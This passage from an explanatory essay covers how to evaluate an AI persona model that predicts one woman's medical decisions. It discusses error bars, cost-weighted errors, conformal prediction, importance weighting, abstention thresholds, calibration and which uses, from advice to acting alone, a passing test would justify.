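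*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate margins of error for related questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual formulas fail on small sets of questions, including sets of related questions, and gets better results from a statistical model that estimates how much scenarios differ. A test of one person will almost always be small enough to have this problem, so it is better to write 30 different scenarios than five versions of each of six.

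**Unequal errors**

Average accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose the sister's model handles 100 decisions, of which 95 are minor, such as the time of an appointment, and five are about major treatment. She considers an error about treatment a thousand times as bad as one about an appointment. If an appointment error counts as one unit of harm, a model that gets ten appointments wrong is 90 percent accurate and does 10 units of harm, while a model that gets one treatment decision wrong is 99 percent accurate but does 1,000 units.

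Srivastava splits the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

A test of predictions addresses only the first factor. The second depends on whether someone notices the error in time, so the same model is less dangerous when it advises her husband than when it signs forms. Srivastava also warns against putting a price on every harm. If the sister says that nobody may ever put her on a ventilator, the tester should check that prohibition separately and should not let correct appointments, however many, make up for violating it.

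Serious decisions also need their own error bound. If the model predicts all 100 decisions correctly, but only five of them are about treatment, the upper bound on its error rate is 3 percent overall and 45 percent for the treatment decisions.

Few people face even 30 serious medical decisions, so researchers could instead build models of 300 patients using the same method and compare each model's prediction with one real decision. That would be far better evidence than exists today, but it would be evidence about the method rather than any one patient's model. To apply the result to the sister, we would have to assume that her record and decision resemble those of the 300 patients.

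### Conformal prediction

A tester can also use the sister's answers to decide which of the model's predictions are definite enough to report. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this by replacing a single prediction with a set of possible answers. For the operation, the set could be "accept", "refuse" or both. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) explains the method and its guarantee.

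Suppose the sister has answered 19 scenarios. For each, the tester calculates a score:

score = 1 − probability that the model gave to her actual answer

A high score means that the model gave her actual answer a low probability. The tester sorts the 19 scores and, for a 90 percent guarantee, takes the 18th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, the set for a new decision includes every answer with a score of at most 0.65, which means every answer the model gives at least a 35 percent chance. If the model gives acceptance 70 percent and refusal 30 percent, the set contains only "accept". If it gives them 60 and 40 percent, the set contains both, and the family has no definite prediction.

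The guarantee holds because, if the new decision is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90 percent, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the set contains her real answer. This is true even if the model is poor, but a poor model gets a higher threshold and so produces more sets that contain both answers. The tester can also use the typical answer to build prediction sets with the same guarantee, and should compare how often the model and the typical answer each produce a set with a single answer.

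A stricter guarantee needs more data. For a 99 percent guarantee, the sister would have to answer at least 99 scenarios, because with fewer the method has to include every possible answer in every prediction.

The guarantee holds on average over decisions, not for each one. Suppose nine in ten of her decisions are routine and one in ten is new. If the sets always contain her answer for the routine decisions and never for the new ones, coverage is still exactly the promised 90 percent. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns of this failure, in which a method covers the familiar cases and systematically misses the unfamiliar ones.

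The argument assumes that the 20 decisions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, so the new one could just as well have been among the 19. A real operation in three years' time is not exchangeable with scenarios she answered at her kitchen table. Using data on the noise of aircraft wings, Tibshirani and colleagues aimed for 90 percent coverage and got 90.2 percent on new cases of the same kind. When they changed the mix of cases, coverage fell to 82.2 percent.

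### Importance weighting

If only the mix of cases has changed, the tester can correct for it. Importance weighting gives each old case the weight

*w*(*x*) = how common such cases are in use ÷ how common they were in the test

Suppose 80 of the sister's 100 test cases were routine and 20 were serious, but half the decisions her husband will face are serious. Each routine case gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each serious one 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. If the model was wrong on 5 percent of the routine cases and 30 percent of the serious ones, its error rate was 10 percent in the test but will be 17.5 percent in use.

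The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer cases. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which here gives 64 instead of 100. Tibshirani and colleagues applied such weights to conformal prediction, and coverage in their experiment returned to 90.8 percent. They knew the correct weights, since they had created the change themselves. A tester would have to estimate them by guessing which decisions the sister is likely to face.

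Even with perfect weights, the method depends on two assumptions. The first, overlap, is that every kind of decision the model will be used to predict had some chance of appearing in the test. The second is that the person would still answer the same question in the same way. The woman's decision about her operation may violate both. None of her earlier choices were about surgery after a stroke, so there are no relevant choices to weight more heavily, and the stroke may have changed what she wants.

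The tester can see only one of the two violations. In weighted conformal prediction, the new decision has a weight too. If 50 old cases each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 10, its share of the total is 10/60, or 17 percent. Under a 90 percent guarantee, a share above 10 percent forces the method to include every possible answer. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition for predictions of numbers, where the result is an interval of infinite width. So if the tester's weights reflect how unusual the operation is, the method gives no definite prediction, which is the right result. But if her response has changed, the calculation won't show it. The weights look normal, and the set contains a single answer that may be wrong.

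We also can't tell how badly a model will do in a situation just from knowing that the situation is new. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from one company supply-chain dataset before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same upheaval, but coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome fell within the predicted set, dropped by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard statistical checks detected a change in all eight tasks but could not be used to identify which predictions would fail. The worst failures occurred in models that relied mainly on a single piece of information, although two other models that did so held up better. Lee found this pattern in one family of statistical models and not in neural networks, so it may not apply to persona models, but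 it is another reason to check whether one fact about the sister dominates the predictions.

### When the record does not settle the matter

The model should sometimes *abstain*, which means giving no prediction and leaving the question to a person, because the sister's record does not settle it. It should abstain when the record contains nothing relevant, when the record supports opposing choices, or when she herself would be undecided.

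How sure the model should be before it answers depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that its prediction is right, *c* the cost of an error and *a* the cost of abstaining, such as the time and distress of a family discussion. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > 1 − *a*/*c*

If an error is 100 times as bad as a family discussion, the model's prediction should replace the discussion only when its confidence is at least 99 percent. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a survey system in which a persona model fills in an answer when its confidence is above 75 percent and otherwise leaves the question to the participant. That threshold makes sense if a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking the participant. It may be about right for a survey, but it is far too low for decisions about surgery.

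The *p* in the formula has to be the model's measured accuracy at that level of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that language models were overconfident on average, and most of all on hard tasks. If the sister's model assigns 99 percent confidence to predictions that are right 85 percent of the time, the rule will let through many predictions it was meant to stop. The tester again needs hundreds of decisions to verify that a model is right 99 percent of the time.

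The same costs give a score for comparing models that abstain with models that don't:

average cost = (*a* × abstentions + *c* × errors) ÷ number of questions

Suppose one model answers 40 of 60 questions and gets two wrong, while another answers all 60 and gets eight wrong. If each unanswered question adds 1 penalty point and each error adds 10, the totals are 40 and 80, so the first model is better. If each error adds only 2, the totals are 24 and 16, so the second model is better.

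Accuracy on the answered questions alone would be a poor score, because a model can raise it by answering only easy ones. The cautious model is right on 38 of 40, or 95 percent, but if it answered only questions on which nearly everyone agrees, the typical answer might also be right on 38 of those 40. The tester should always score the typical answer on the same questions the model answered.

A test should also check whether the model abstains for the right reason. One way is to remove every letter that mentions nursing homes and ask the nursing-home questions again. A model that was relying on those letters should now abstain more often. If it gives the same answers with the same confidence, either other letters contain the same information or the answers never came from her record. Another way, used in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), is to vary the penalty for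 errors and see whether a frozen model changes its decisions about when to abstain.

A developer can also require a minimum amount of evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which builds profiles of users from their activity on online platforms, attributes a long-term preference to a user only if at least 20 explicit or 50 implicit signals support it. Those thresholds suit clicks and likes, but few people make 20 explicit statements about life support, and a single clear one, made seriously to a doctor, could be enough. For the sister, a better minimum would be that two readers agree a passage is relevant to the question.

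While she is well, it is also worth asking her about each decision on which the model abstains. *EgoVeil* (2026) tested this idea on privacy decisions about video from wearable cameras. The system could ask users about 5 percent of decisions, and it predicted later decisions better when it chose the questions itself than when another method chose the same number. The users' replies came from existing annotations, not live questioning. The sister's replies would improve her model but also change it, so the tester would need new scenarios for the next test.

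### What a pass would license

A model that is good enough for one use may be unfit for another, because an error can do more harm in some uses than in others before someone catches it.

| Use | What the test would have to show |
|---|---|
| Finding passages for the family to read | The search finds what a careful reader would find |
| Advising the husband | The model beats the typical answer, demographics and strangers' records at the relevant distance, and he predicts better with it than without it |
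| Acting once he approves | In addition, few serious errors when the model carries out whole tasks, and evidence that he notices the ones it makes |
| Deciding small, reversible matters alone | A few hundred real decisions of that kind, with an error rate that she accepts |
| Deciding about an operation alone | Hundreds of independent decisions of similar seriousness, made under real stakes |

For every row except the first, the sister must also have agreed to the use, however accurate the model is. Similarly, students interviewed for *Assistant or Actor?* gave an AI agent a lot of freedom with advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* suggests letting users hand over the execution of a task while naming the points where the AI must stop for approval. The sister could name these points in writing, and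 say which need her husband's approval, which need a doctor's and which nobody may delegate.

No test of one person can meet the standard in the last row, because nobody makes hundreds of life-or-death decisions. One could object that this standard is unfair, since relatives mispredict about a third of patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios and hospitals let them decide without any test. If the model were shown to be right more often than her husband, refusing to let it decide could lead to more decisions she would not have wanted.

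The objection is a good reason to let a tested model advise, and to give its advice more weight when a patient has no relatives. It is a weaker reason to let the model decide alone. A doctor can ask the husband why he thinks his wife would refuse, and he can say that he isn't sure or that she has changed since the stroke. The evidence that the model predicts her choices better than he does would also come mostly from scenarios she answered while well, and the model may not be more accurate when the choice is about a real operation. The husband's predictions may also be less accurate then, but he will be at her bedside and can take into account what has happened since she answered.

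Srivastava would limit any authorization to one configuration, a fixed period and stated conditions. For the sister, this could mean that her husband may consult the model for two years or until the base model changes, but only about treatments whose main considerations appear in her record. He must also see the typical answer and the relevant passages next to each prediction. If she had a stroke and a surgeon offered her the operation her sister was offered, the model would probably have to abstain. Her husband would still have the passages, what he knows of her, and the reasons she gave when she answered the most similar scenarios.
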